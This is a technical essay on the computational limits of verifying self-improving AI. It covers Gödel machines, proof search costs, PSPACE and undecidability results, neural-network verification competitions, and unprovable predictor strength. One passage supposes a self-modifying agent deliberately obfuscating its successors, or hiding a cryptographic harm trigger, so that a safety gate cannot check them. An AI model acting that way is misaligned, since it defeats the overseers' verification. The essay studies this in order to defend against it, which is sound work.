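The global optimality theorem covers only rewrites for which the searcher has found a proof, so it doesn't imply that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A machine without axioms about rewards can't prove any target theorem, so it runs its original solver for its whole lifetime and still satisfies the global optimality theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims to transfer the guarantee to another self-improving design by proving that design equivalent to the Gödel machine, but an equivalence would transfer this limitation too.

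Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, writes in a note on the paper that assuming a searcher able to work out such utilities "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, then building one must be as hard as building general AI, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in the searcher.

The guarantee is strong because the machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on without it, but this also makes proofs harder to find. The machine has to put an upper limit on the value of carrying on, including the value of discoveries its searcher hasn't made yet. Schmidhuber replies that the proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For instance, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines may clearly be worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

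He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, suppose an agent has no food and the shops close in half an hour. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting out now is better than going hungry, and plan the route later.

A further difficulty arises when a rewrite leaves the machine with a proof searcher. The machine may need to trust what the new searcher will prove, and Löb's theorem restricts such trust. Schmidhuber states that any proof of a target theorem automatically covers all later self-modifications the rewrite affects. This describes what the proof must establish but doesn't show that such a proof exists.

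### Improvements that have no proof

In an account for general readers, Schmidhuber stresses that a Gödel machine can't overcome the limits of computability or of theorem proving. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and these may include target theorems. The machine doesn't make improvements whose target theorems are unprovable, however much time it has. If its time and memory are limited, it also doesn't make improvements whose proofs would require more than it has.

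Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving a substantial fact about one particular program, which is all a target theorem requires. Schmidhuber therefore concedes more than he needs to when he writes that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements would be provably useful.

He also mentions Manuel Blum's 1967 *speed-up theorem*, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. The theorem applies to any computable degree of speed-up. For an exponential one, it states that there is a function *f*, with only 0 and 1 as values, such that for every program that computes *f*, another computes it exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes 2^1,000 steps on an input outside those exceptions, the second takes at most 1,000.

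The function comes from a construction like the one behind `contrary`. The construction chooses *f*(*n*) by simulating the first *n* programs on input *n*, each with a time allowance. Among those that finish in time, it takes the lowest-numbered program that *f* has not yet contradicted and makes *f*(*n*) differ from that program's answer. Eventually *f* contradicts any program that finishes in time on infinitely many inputs, so a correct program for *f* must exceed its allowance on all but finitely many inputs.

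Programs with low numbers get the largest allowances, and simulating them takes up most of the work. But *f* contradicts each program at most once. A programmer who knew which of the first *k* programs *f* ever contradicts, and on which inputs, could store this in a table and stop simulating those programs. A larger *k* gives a faster program, and there is no largest *k*. However, no algorithm can fill in these tables in general, because *f* may later contradict a program that it has not contradicted so far.

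There would therefore always be a better version of a Gödel machine rewarded for computing *f* quickly, but the machine could adopt only versions whose tables it could prove correct. The problem is less serious if the machine has a finite life, because it then meets only finitely many inputs, and the speed-up may begin only at inputs larger than any it meets.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate that relies on proofs must miss some improvements. Under their one-task score, replacing *p* with *q* is an improvement if *q* eventually outputs 1 on input 0 and *p* never does. An algorithm can go through a theory's proofs one by one and list every improvement they establish, but no algorithm can list every true improvement. Such a list would eventually include replacing *p* with "print 1" for every program *p* that never outputs 1 on input 0. Never outputting 1 on input 0 would then be semi-decidable,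 but it is not, just as running forever is not.

A theory that proves only true improvements cannot prove all of them. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those to the algorithm by hand and complete the list. Adding axioms helps with particular cases, but the same argument applies to the larger theory.

For this score, though, the only missing proofs are about the machine's current program, *p*. If *q* outputs 1, a record of its run proves that it does, but there may be no proof that *p* never does. When *p* is "print 0", that proof exists, so every improvement has a proof.

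Schmidhuber describes a relaxed target theorem that avoids the problem here. It uses "≥" in place of ">", so the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change won't make things worse. A proof that *q* scores 1 is then enough, whatever *p* does, though the machine will also make some pointless changes. This doesn't work for every score. If a program scores 1 for halting on every input, the machine still lacks the proofs it needs about the candidates themselves.

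### What it costs to search for a proof

Even when a proof exists, the searcher has to find it. Schmidhuber's initial searcher uses *universal search*, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs all possible proof techniques side by side and gives the shorter ones more time:

```
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for every proof technique w of at most i bits:
        run w for 2^(i - length of w) steps, then undo its effects
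```

In round 10, a technique of 3 bits gets 128 steps and one of 10 bits gets a single step. The designers choose the encoding so that no technique's code is the beginning of another's. This keeps the total for round *i* within 2^*i* steps, and a technique of *L* bits gets about 2^−*L* of the time.

This is much better than writing out all possible proofs in order of length, because a short program can produce a very long proof. It is also as fast as possible in one technical sense. If some technique proves a whole family of theorems in a certain time, universal search takes at most a constant multiple of that time, however hard the theorems become. But the constant is roughly 2^*L*. Suppose that the right technique needs a million steps to write its proof and have it checked, and that the machine performs 10¹⁵ steps a second:

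| Length of the technique | Time to find the proof |
|---|---|
| 50 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37 years |
| 70 bits | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 38 million years |

These figures count only the technique's share of the time, and the rounds can make the search up to four times longer. In the usual text encoding, 80 bits is ten characters, while the three-line Python program that prints its own length takes more than 500.

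Schmidhuber estimates that such constants are typically far larger than 10^1,000 in earlier methods by Levin and by Marcus Hutter, and complains that those methods can never get rid of them because their searchers are fixed. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first replacement with the original searcher, so it must undergo the full slowdown at least once. After that it can save time by reusing techniques that have already worked.

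The designers can also shorten the search when they set up the machine. If they give a useful technique a code of 10 bits instead of 80, the search takes about a microsecond. The search time therefore depends almost entirely on how well they guess what kind of proof the machine will need. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the practical question of which generally useful theorems designers should supply as axioms, so that the machine needn't prove them from scratch.

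### Attempts to build one

In 2011 Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, knew of no earlier full implementation of the Gödel machine. When they tried to write one, they found that the original specification left some points unclear. For example, it didn't make explicit how `switchbit` was connected to `switchprog` or where the machine's state stored its model of the environment.

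Their revised version describes the future by the instructions the machine is about to execute, not by clock time. The target theorem then compares "wait until *t*, then run `switchprog`" with "carry on with the solver and searcher". They also specify that the machine must judge a rewrite by its current utility function, not the one it would have afterwards. Otherwise, a rewrite could qualify as an improvement just by changing the utility function.

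By then they had built a virtual machine that could run a specially designed self-referential language, and they described the full Gödel machine as ongoing work. Two years later, MIRI, an AI safety research institute, interviewed Steunebrink about the project (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, 2013). A program written in the language, which was called Sleight, had about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect and change its own running code on an average desktop computer. Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved.

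Steunebrink was still working on a formal description of the system that the system itself could use, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about code that is running, has limited resources and contains the prover. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a rewrite that the machine made after proving it useful. Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could program such a machine, start it and then leave it alone. He was also working on a different kind of system, and thought that people might have to raise an AI with tests and corrections, much as they would a child.

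Programs that write formal proofs have improved greatly since then. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system in which language models split a difficult theorem into simpler statements and try to prove each one. Lean, a formal proof checker, then verifies the results. In universal search, a language model would provide a better guess about which proofs to try. If it produces a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, the search takes about 10,000 attempts, regardless of the proof's length. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. This could remove most of the computation in the table, though *Gödel's Poetry* still calls it difficult to generate formally verified proofs.

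Even with better provers, someone still has to write the axioms. A mathematician's theorem comes with a precise statement and settled axioms, but a target theorem for a modern AI system would need a formal description of a large neural network, the computer that runs it and the people who use it. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from such a description, but not that the description is true.

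In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point to the related difficulty that developers judge learning systems by noisy measurements. They still require a certificate for each change, but they accept a weaker guarantee by replacing the proof with statistical evidence of improvement on a specified evaluation. The similarly named Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites and doesn't require proofs.

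### Could people do better without a proof?

Schmidhuber answers the objection that his machine ignores unprovable improvements by saying that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is correct if it means that a person who starts from the same axioms can't prove more than the machine can. But a person can adopt a change without a proof, as engineers do when they install a new version because it did well in tests.

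Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* let a program modify itself without first proving that the change would help. From time to time, it undid the modifications that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Such a program can benefit from a change that nobody could prove to be an improvement, but it can also keep a useless change that happened to precede a run of good luck. Schmidhuber therefore regards the Gödel machine as more powerful in theory.

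His better defence is that the target theorem concerns *expected* utility. Suppose a new sorting routine was faster than the old one on 990 of the last 1,000 jobs. No proof shows that it will be faster on the next job. But if the axioms state that future jobs come from the same unknown source as past ones, the machine can read the results from its memory and may be able to prove that switching raises its expected reward. It can then use evidence from tests much as an engineer does.

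The proof depends on the axiom about future jobs being true, and the engineer makes the same assumption. If the jobs change, she can stop believing that they resemble the old ones, even if she had never considered the possibility before. But the machine can replace an axiom only after proving, from the axioms it has, that the replacement is worthwhile. Its designers can give it a large set *M* of possible environments, and experience will then shift its expectations among them, but never to an environment outside *M*.

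## Finite machines: questions that are decidable but too expensive

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern machines with unlimited memory, and no such machine exists. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no inputs and returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same steps forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the computer ever halts, or ever takes a given action, by simulating it until it stops or repeats a state. Undecidability then seems irrelevant to any agent that engineers can build.

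This objection is correct, and it also covers self-modification, because the agent's program is stored in its memory. Rewriting the program only moves the computer from one state to another. Consider an agent with three bits, where one bit is its program and the other two store a number from 0 to 3. While the program bit is 0, the agent adds 1 to the number at each step, and while it is 1, the agent subtracts 1. When the number reaches 3, the agent sets its program bit to 1, and when the number reaches 0, it sets the bit back to 0. Starting with both the number and the program bit at 0, the agent passes through six states and returns to the first. Following it for these six steps proves that it will never be in the state with program bit 0 and number 3, no matter how many times it rewrites its program.

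Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, a problem engineers call *state explosion*. An agent with 300 bits of memory, enough for 37 characters of text, has about 10⁹⁰ states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 41 billion digits.

### Will it ever reach a forbidden state?

Engineers usually describe a finite machine with a short program or circuit that computes the next state from the current one, rather than by listing every state. Deciding whether a machine described this way will ever reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

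If the machine has no inputs, the algorithm needs *n* bits to store the current state and about *n* more to count the steps. After 2ⁿ steps the machine must have repeated a state, so the algorithm can stop. Inputs complicate this, because one state can then lead to several others. Walter Savitch found a method for this case in 1970. To check whether state A can lead to state B within 2^*k* steps, the algorithm tries every possible halfway state C. For each one, it checks whether A can lead to C and C to B, each within half as many steps. It does these smaller checks the same way, one after another, reusing the same memory. For an agent with 300 bits, the method needs roughly 300² bits of memory, about 11 kilobytes, but it would run for far longer than the age of the universe.

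No question in PSPACE is harder than predicting whether a compactly described finite machine will reach a forbidden state. Each question in PSPACE has an algorithm that answers it with a polynomial amount of memory, and that algorithm and its memory form a finite machine with a compact description. If "has answered yes" is the machine's forbidden state, a fast way to predict forbidden states would also answer that question quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

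### Planning with incomplete information

Designers may also want to know whether any policy, or rule for choosing actions, would do well enough in a given world. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied this in 1987 for worlds with finitely many states, where each action has a known cost and leads to other states with known probabilities. If the agent can always see which state the world is in, a fast algorithm finds the best policy. If the agent gets only partial clues, deciding whether some policy keeps the expected total cost within a given limit is PSPACE-complete, even when the agent acts for fewer steps than the world has states.

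The problem is hard because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps. State explosion isn't the cause, because the states are written out in full.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every such finite world whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This doesn't contradict the finite-memory objection, because their theorem also puts no limit on how much the agent remembers. An agent with *n* bits of memory can follow only finitely many plans, and an algorithm can calculate the chance of success for each.

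### Every finite size at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that considering only finite machines does not solve the problem of verification. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a language that describes objects and the relations between them with words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". An example is "every server has a backup, and no server is its own backup". For any one finite network, an algorithm can check this sentence by going through the servers. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide which sentences are true of *every* finite collection of objects. No algorithm can even confirm all the sentences that are true of every finite collection.

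The proof turns a program *M* into a sentence that describes a halting run of *M*. The objects in a collection stand for moments and memory cells, and the relations record which moment follows which, *M*'s state at each moment and what each cell contains. The sentence requires the run to start correctly, follow *M*'s instructions throughout and end with *M* halting. If *M* halts, the record of its run is a finite collection that satisfies the sentence. If *M* runs forever, no finite collection satisfies the sentence, so its negation is true of all of them. An algorithm that confirmed every sentence true of all finite collections would therefore confirm every case in which a program never halts, which no algorithm can do.

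Gumbau Mezquita uses the theorem to argue against the proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to machines that always halt. He accepts that an algorithm can check any one finite configuration, but says that a guarantee must hold for whichever configuration self-modification produces next, and therefore for all finite sizes at once.

Most designers don't need a guarantee that holds for every memory size. If an agent can't acquire more than *n* bits of memory, all its possible successors are among the same 2ⁿ states, so checking one machine covers them all. Memory has no fixed limit only if the agent can add hardware, for instance by renting servers. Its designers then need a guarantee for every size, but only for one agent and one property, and a single proof may provide it. For example, a proof that an output filter never emits a forbidden output doesn't depend on how much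 memory the filtered program has.

Engineers sometimes need to know whether a design works at every size. For example, a communication protocol should work for any number of computers. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can check this for every protocol. People still prove particular protocols correct, often by showing that a working network still works after adding one more computer.

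For a single fixed size, Gumbau Mezquita also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications can't be checked in less than exponential time. This doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE would rule out polynomial-time algorithms but not one that takes *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. His example is chess on boards of any size, which he calls PSPACE-complete. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on such boards requires exponential time if no rule limits the length of a game, so in that case no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

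### Predicting a program without running it

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein could prove this outright because of the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that some questions can be answered in a given time but not in much less. Choose a time limit *T*, which may grow with the length of the input, and write this program:

```
d(p):
    run p on its own text for T steps
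    if p has answered "yes": answer "no"
    else: answer "yes"
```

Suppose some program *p* always gives the same answers as `d` and never takes more than *T* steps. When `d` runs on the text of *p*, it obtains *p*'s answer and gives the opposite one, which contradicts the assumption. So no program can always give the same answers as `d` within *T* steps. The program `d` itself needs only somewhat more time, because simulating a step takes longer than performing it.

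The theorem implies that a gate with much less time than its candidates can't always be right. If it could, reversing its verdicts on whether programs answer "yes" on their own text would give the same answers as `d` in less time than the theorem allows. A similar theorem applies to memory, so a gate can't in general predict candidates that use much more memory than it has.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out its result with much less effort than running it step by step. A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* is not irreducible, because it takes *n* steps while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer almost immediately. The hierarchy theorem implies that some computations have no large shortcut, but it doesn't show which everyday programs lack one. Wolfram's favourite candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, a simple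 rule for colouring rows of cells black or white that produces random-looking patterns. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the colour of the *n*th cell in its central column requires at least about *n* steps.

A gate has to predict only the property it is checking, and that property can be predictable even if the program is irreducible. For example, if a program computes Rule 30 and can print only "black" or "white", we may be unable to predict its next word, but we know that every word it prints will be one of those two.

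### Neural networks

Neural network layers often apply ReLU, a simple function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Verification tools typically check whether any input in a permitted range leads to a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks if linear inequalities define both the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

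The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", where each letter is true or false. Deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true is NP-complete. In the network, each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For the example clause, ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network adds up these numbers for all the clauses. A second output adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for every input *x*, which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Both outputs are 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle, so deciding whether the network can output two zeros is at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

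Language models use a type of network called a transformer. In 2024, Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange asked whether a given transformer encoder, a version that reads a text and accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one text. They found this question undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable if the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does, but some versions of the question are then NEXPTIME-hard. They are at least as hard as every question whose "yes" answers have certificates of exponential length. The time hierarchy theorem implies, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer NEXPTIME-hard questions.

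### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, researchers have held an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools, which had to answer 3,373 questions in the main track. Many questions were about whether a slight change to an image could change how a network classifies it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

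This tool calculates upper and lower bounds on each number in the network. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the question into cases. Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and we want to show that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, which proves only that the sum is at most 2. But if *x* is positive, the second term is 0, and if *x* is negative, the first term is 0, so the sum is at most 1. A network with *k* ReLUs may require up to 2^*k* cases, although good bounds usually make most of them unnecessary.

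The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 |
| Two vision transformers | classifying small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| Three residual networks | classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 400 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 |

Because α,β-CROWN left only 209 questions open in the whole track, it must have settled at least 191 of the 400 about the residual networks. Verification therefore works for some questions about networks with a few million parameters. The count doesn't show whether α,β-CROWN settled any of the 18 questions about VGGNet16, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers were small because their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020,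 has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers.

VGGNet16 was already in the previous year's competition, which α,β-CROWN also won. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from α,β-CROWN's developers that a new way of discarding cases cut the size of some control problems and their total running time by more than half. But if every split doubles the work, doubling the speed allows only one more split in the same time.

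Networks can also be hard to verify even when their developers have trained them to be easy to verify. In preparation for the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers by a method that favours verifiable networks, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It ran out of time on 2,994. It failed on 6.6% of the questions about one network and 14.3% of those about a wider version of the same network.

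The verifiers themselves have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample, and one did so 955 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is not on that list, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues from complexity theory that advanced AI becomes impossible to verify just when verification matters most. Errors by more capable systems can do more harm, so people will tolerate fewer of them. Yao claims that checking whether a system's error rate is low enough then becomes intractable. If so, society must limit what AI can do, accept risks it can't verify, or find a kind of safety that doesn't depend on verification.

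The main theorem concerns systems with *m* true-or-false inputs, and the error rate is the share of input combinations on which the system acts unsafely. Yao converts any logical formula with *m* variables into a system that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. A single unsafe combination gives an error rate of 2^−*m*, so showing that the rate is lower than this means showing that the formula is always true. That question is *coNP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions whose "no" answers have short certificates, in this case one unsafe input.

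This proof works only for thresholds below 2^−*m*, but Yao's summary applies it to any practical threshold and gives one error in a million as an example. One in a million is below 2^−*m* only if *m* is 19 or less, and a computer can test every input combination of such a system, since there are at most 524,288. For larger systems the theorem doesn't cover this threshold, and random tests can be enough. If three million randomly chosen inputs cause no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, however large *m* is. An exact answer can still be hard to obtain if the true rate is very close to the threshold. With 100 inputs, the theorem applies only to thresholds below about one error in 10³⁰. The argument therefore holds only if tolerance for errors falls exponentially as systems grow, and the paper gives no reason to expect that.

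Yao defends the focus on worst cases by pointing out that a capable system with the wrong goals, unlike a random test, may look for the rare situations in which it can do harm. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests, but it concerns the worst input to one system, whereas coNP-completeness concerns the worst system a verifier could receive. A system designed to be easy to check stays easy to check even if an adversary chooses its inputs.

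The paper also claims that robustly safe networks have measure zero, so a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being one. The proof is inconsistent because it assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. Under that assumption, a network with more than the required margin stays safe after any small enough change, so the safe networks around it fill a region of positive volume. In Yao's own experiment with 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have included none.

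Even if safe systems were that rare, their rarity would matter little unless developers picked systems at random. Hardly any random text is a working sorting program, yet programmers write sorting programs all the time.

Young's short research summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether a set of ambiguous terms has an interpretation that satisfies given constraints. Young proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, and doesn't conclude that verification is hopeless. These limits hold in all 2ⁿ states of the robot's n-bit memory, so nobody has to search those states.

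### Hard questions with easy cases

A question can be NP-complete even if most of the cases people care about are easy. The puzzle about clauses, called SAT, was the first question proved NP-complete, but chip designers use programs called SAT solvers to settle cases with millions of variables. A solver guesses a value for a variable, works out what follows, and records the reason for each dead end so that it never repeats the mistake. This works well on formulas from real designs, where a few variables often determine many others.

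The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The claim that 16 pigeons can each have one of 15 holes to themselves is false and has only 240 variables when written as clauses, but an ordinary solver can run for a very long time without refuting it. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the kind of reasoning such solvers use, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person can see at once that the claim is false, and a solver that can count can refute it quickly.

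State explosion doesn't always make a machine infeasible to check. In 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues described a method for checking machines with more than 10²⁰ states, which uses formulas to represent huge sets of states without listing them. Many questions about neural networks are also easy to settle. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool that computes bounds but never splits a question into cases, and it still settled 1,551 of the 3,373 questions.

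However, a self-modifying agent may not send its gate typical cases. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that turns a network into another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. Its developers use it to create difficult tests, but an agent could have the same effect on its own code, either by accident when rewriting it for speed or on purpose. For example, suppose a candidate does harm if a cryptographic function of its input equals a certain stored number. Finding an input that triggers the harm, or proving that there is none, may take more computation than any computer can perform.

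But the gate can stay sound without solving this problem by rejecting every candidate it fails to verify in time. An agent that wants its changes approved therefore has to write successors that are easy to check, much as Kaulen trained networks to be easier to verify.

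## Why strong predictors resist mathematical proof

To choose good actions, an agent has to predict their results. Computing time is the main limit on verifying finite machines, but prediction is also limited by program length, even with unlimited time and memory. A predictor that can learn every simple pattern can't be simple itself, and beyond a certain level of predictive strength, nobody can prove that a particular program reaches that level.

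### Complexity as program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million characters of "010101…" have a low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

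Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that mathematics can establish high complexity only up to a point. For any consistent theory that Gödel's incompleteness theorems cover, there is a number *L* such that the theory doesn't prove "*K*(*x*) > *L*" for any particular *x*. The proof uses this program:

```
search(L):
    go through all the theory's proofs, one by one
    if a proof shows that K(x) > L for some x: print x and stop
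```

Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus 15 bits to write down *L* = 20,000. If the theory proved that some *x* had a complexity above 20,000, the program would print such an *x*, which would therefore have a complexity of at most 10,015. The theory could also prove this lower figure, because a proof can list the steps of the program's run, so the theory would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that any string has a complexity above 20,000, even though nearly every string of 30,000 bits does. The same argument shows that no algorithm can compute *K*, because the program could use such an algorithm instead of searching for proofs.

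### Ideal predictors that nobody can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor, now called *Solomonoff induction*, that uses every program that might be generating the data. A program of *ℓ* bits starts with a weight of about 2^−*ℓ*. After each observation, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to it. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

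*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) describes a guaranteed limit on the predictor's error. If a program with weight *w* generates the data, the total expected error over all time is at most ln(1/*w*), where the error at each step is a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. For a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 69, however long the data continue.

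Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent called AIXI, which chooses the action with the highest expected future reward according to such a mixture. Neither the original method nor AIXI is computable, because some programs never produce their next output and no algorithm can identify all of them.

No computable predictor, however well designed, can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents his argument. Sterkenburg adds that even a predictor that learned all computable sequences would count as universal only if nature produces only computable patterns, which is hard to establish.

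### A sequence that a predictor always gets wrong

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a computable method could at least learn all the *simple* sequences. In his model, a predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always halts with a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, even if nobody knows when that has happened. There is no limit on the time, memory or data it may use.

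For any predictor `p`, we can write a program that generates a sequence:

```
history = empty
repeat:
    bit = 1 - p(history)
    print bit, and add it to history
```

A program that runs the predictor `p` and prints the opposite of each guess makes `p` wrong about every bit. For example, if `p` first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the program prints the very simple sequence 101010…. Guessing with probabilities doesn't help much, since the program can print whichever bit `p` considers less likely, and `p` then does no better than a coin toss.

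This program is only a fixed number of bits, *c*, longer than the predictor `p` it contains. Suppose `p` learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It doesn't learn the sequence above, so that sequence has complexity greater than *n*. The complexity of `p` is therefore greater than *n* − *c*.

A complex sequence can be easy to learn. If a sequence starts with a million coin flips and then continues with zeros forever, a program that always guesses 0 learns it. But learning *all* the sequences up to a given complexity requires a long program.

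Legg also shows that about *n* bits are enough. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. A predictor that has *h* stored in its code can run all the programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed one more bit than it has seen. It then copies the next bit from the first of these that agrees with the data. Eventually only the programs that print forever produce enough bits to be considered, and the predictor settles on one that generates the sequence.

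Writing down *h* takes up to *n* + 1 bits, nearly the whole length of this predictor. No algorithm can compute *h* from *n*. If one could, the predictor would need only the few bits that specify *n*, but we have just seen that it needs about *n* bits.

### A strength that nobody can prove

The lower bound and Chaitin's theorem together give Legg's main result. If a theory could prove that a particular program `p` learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, then by the argument above it could also prove that *K*(`p`) > *n* − *c*. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove this of any program once *n* is large enough. So for each such theory there is a number *m* such that, when *n* exceeds *m*, the theory can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, although infinitely many predictors do. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of theory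 and programming language, *m* would be "in the order of 1000" bits, the length of about 125 characters of text.

The theory can still prove that such predictors exist, and that at least one is on the list of programs made by putting every possible value of *h* into the construction above. For *n* = 5,000, the list has fewer than 2^5,001 programs, but if *m* is about 1,000, the theory can't prove that any particular program on it is such a predictor. Adding the correct value of *h* as an axiom would solve the problem, but nobody would have grounds for believing that value over another.

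### Must AI become an experimental science?

Legg thinks that designing ever more general predictors will eventually become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because highly complex theories are very difficult to analyse in practice. He considers the unprovability theorem a stronger result because it makes the analysis impossible even in theory. He extends both results to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded, and concludes that we can't use mathematics to discover extremely powerful agents of this kind.

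The practical reason is plausible, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to, because the theorem concerns a property that no usable predictor has. One can write a program, the generator, that goes through all other programs, returning to each one infinitely often. To produce its *k*th bit, the generator runs the program whose turn it is on the bits so far, for up to 2^*k* steps. If that program guesses the next bit in time, the generator prints the opposite bit. Otherwise, it prints 0.

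A predictor that always finishes within a fixed time, whether a minute or a century, will eventually meet this time limit. From then on it makes an error whenever its turn comes, so it never learns the sequence, even though a short program can print it. Once *n* is large enough to include that program, every such predictor fails Legg's standard.

Experiments can't establish the property either, because it concerns infinitely many sequences, each infinitely long, and a predictor that has been right about a trillion bits may be wrong about the next. But experiments can measure how well a predictor does on particular data for a limited time, and mathematics can sometimes help with that too.

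Sterkenburg, for example, describes a guarantee for weighted averages of predictors. Suppose we combine 1,024 predictors, starting with equal weights and updating them as in Solomonoff's method. We score each prediction by its *log loss*, which is 0 if the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of 100%, 1 if it gave 50%, 2 if it gave 25%, and so on. On every possible sequence, the combination's total loss is at most 10 higher than that of the best predictor. This is because the combination gives every sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the best predictor gives it, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The proof doesn't depend on how the predictors work, so they can be enormous neural networks that nobody understands.

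Safety properties can also be independent of complexity. The proof that an output filter never emits a forbidden output doesn't depend on which program it filters, so that program could be one of Legg's strong predictors.

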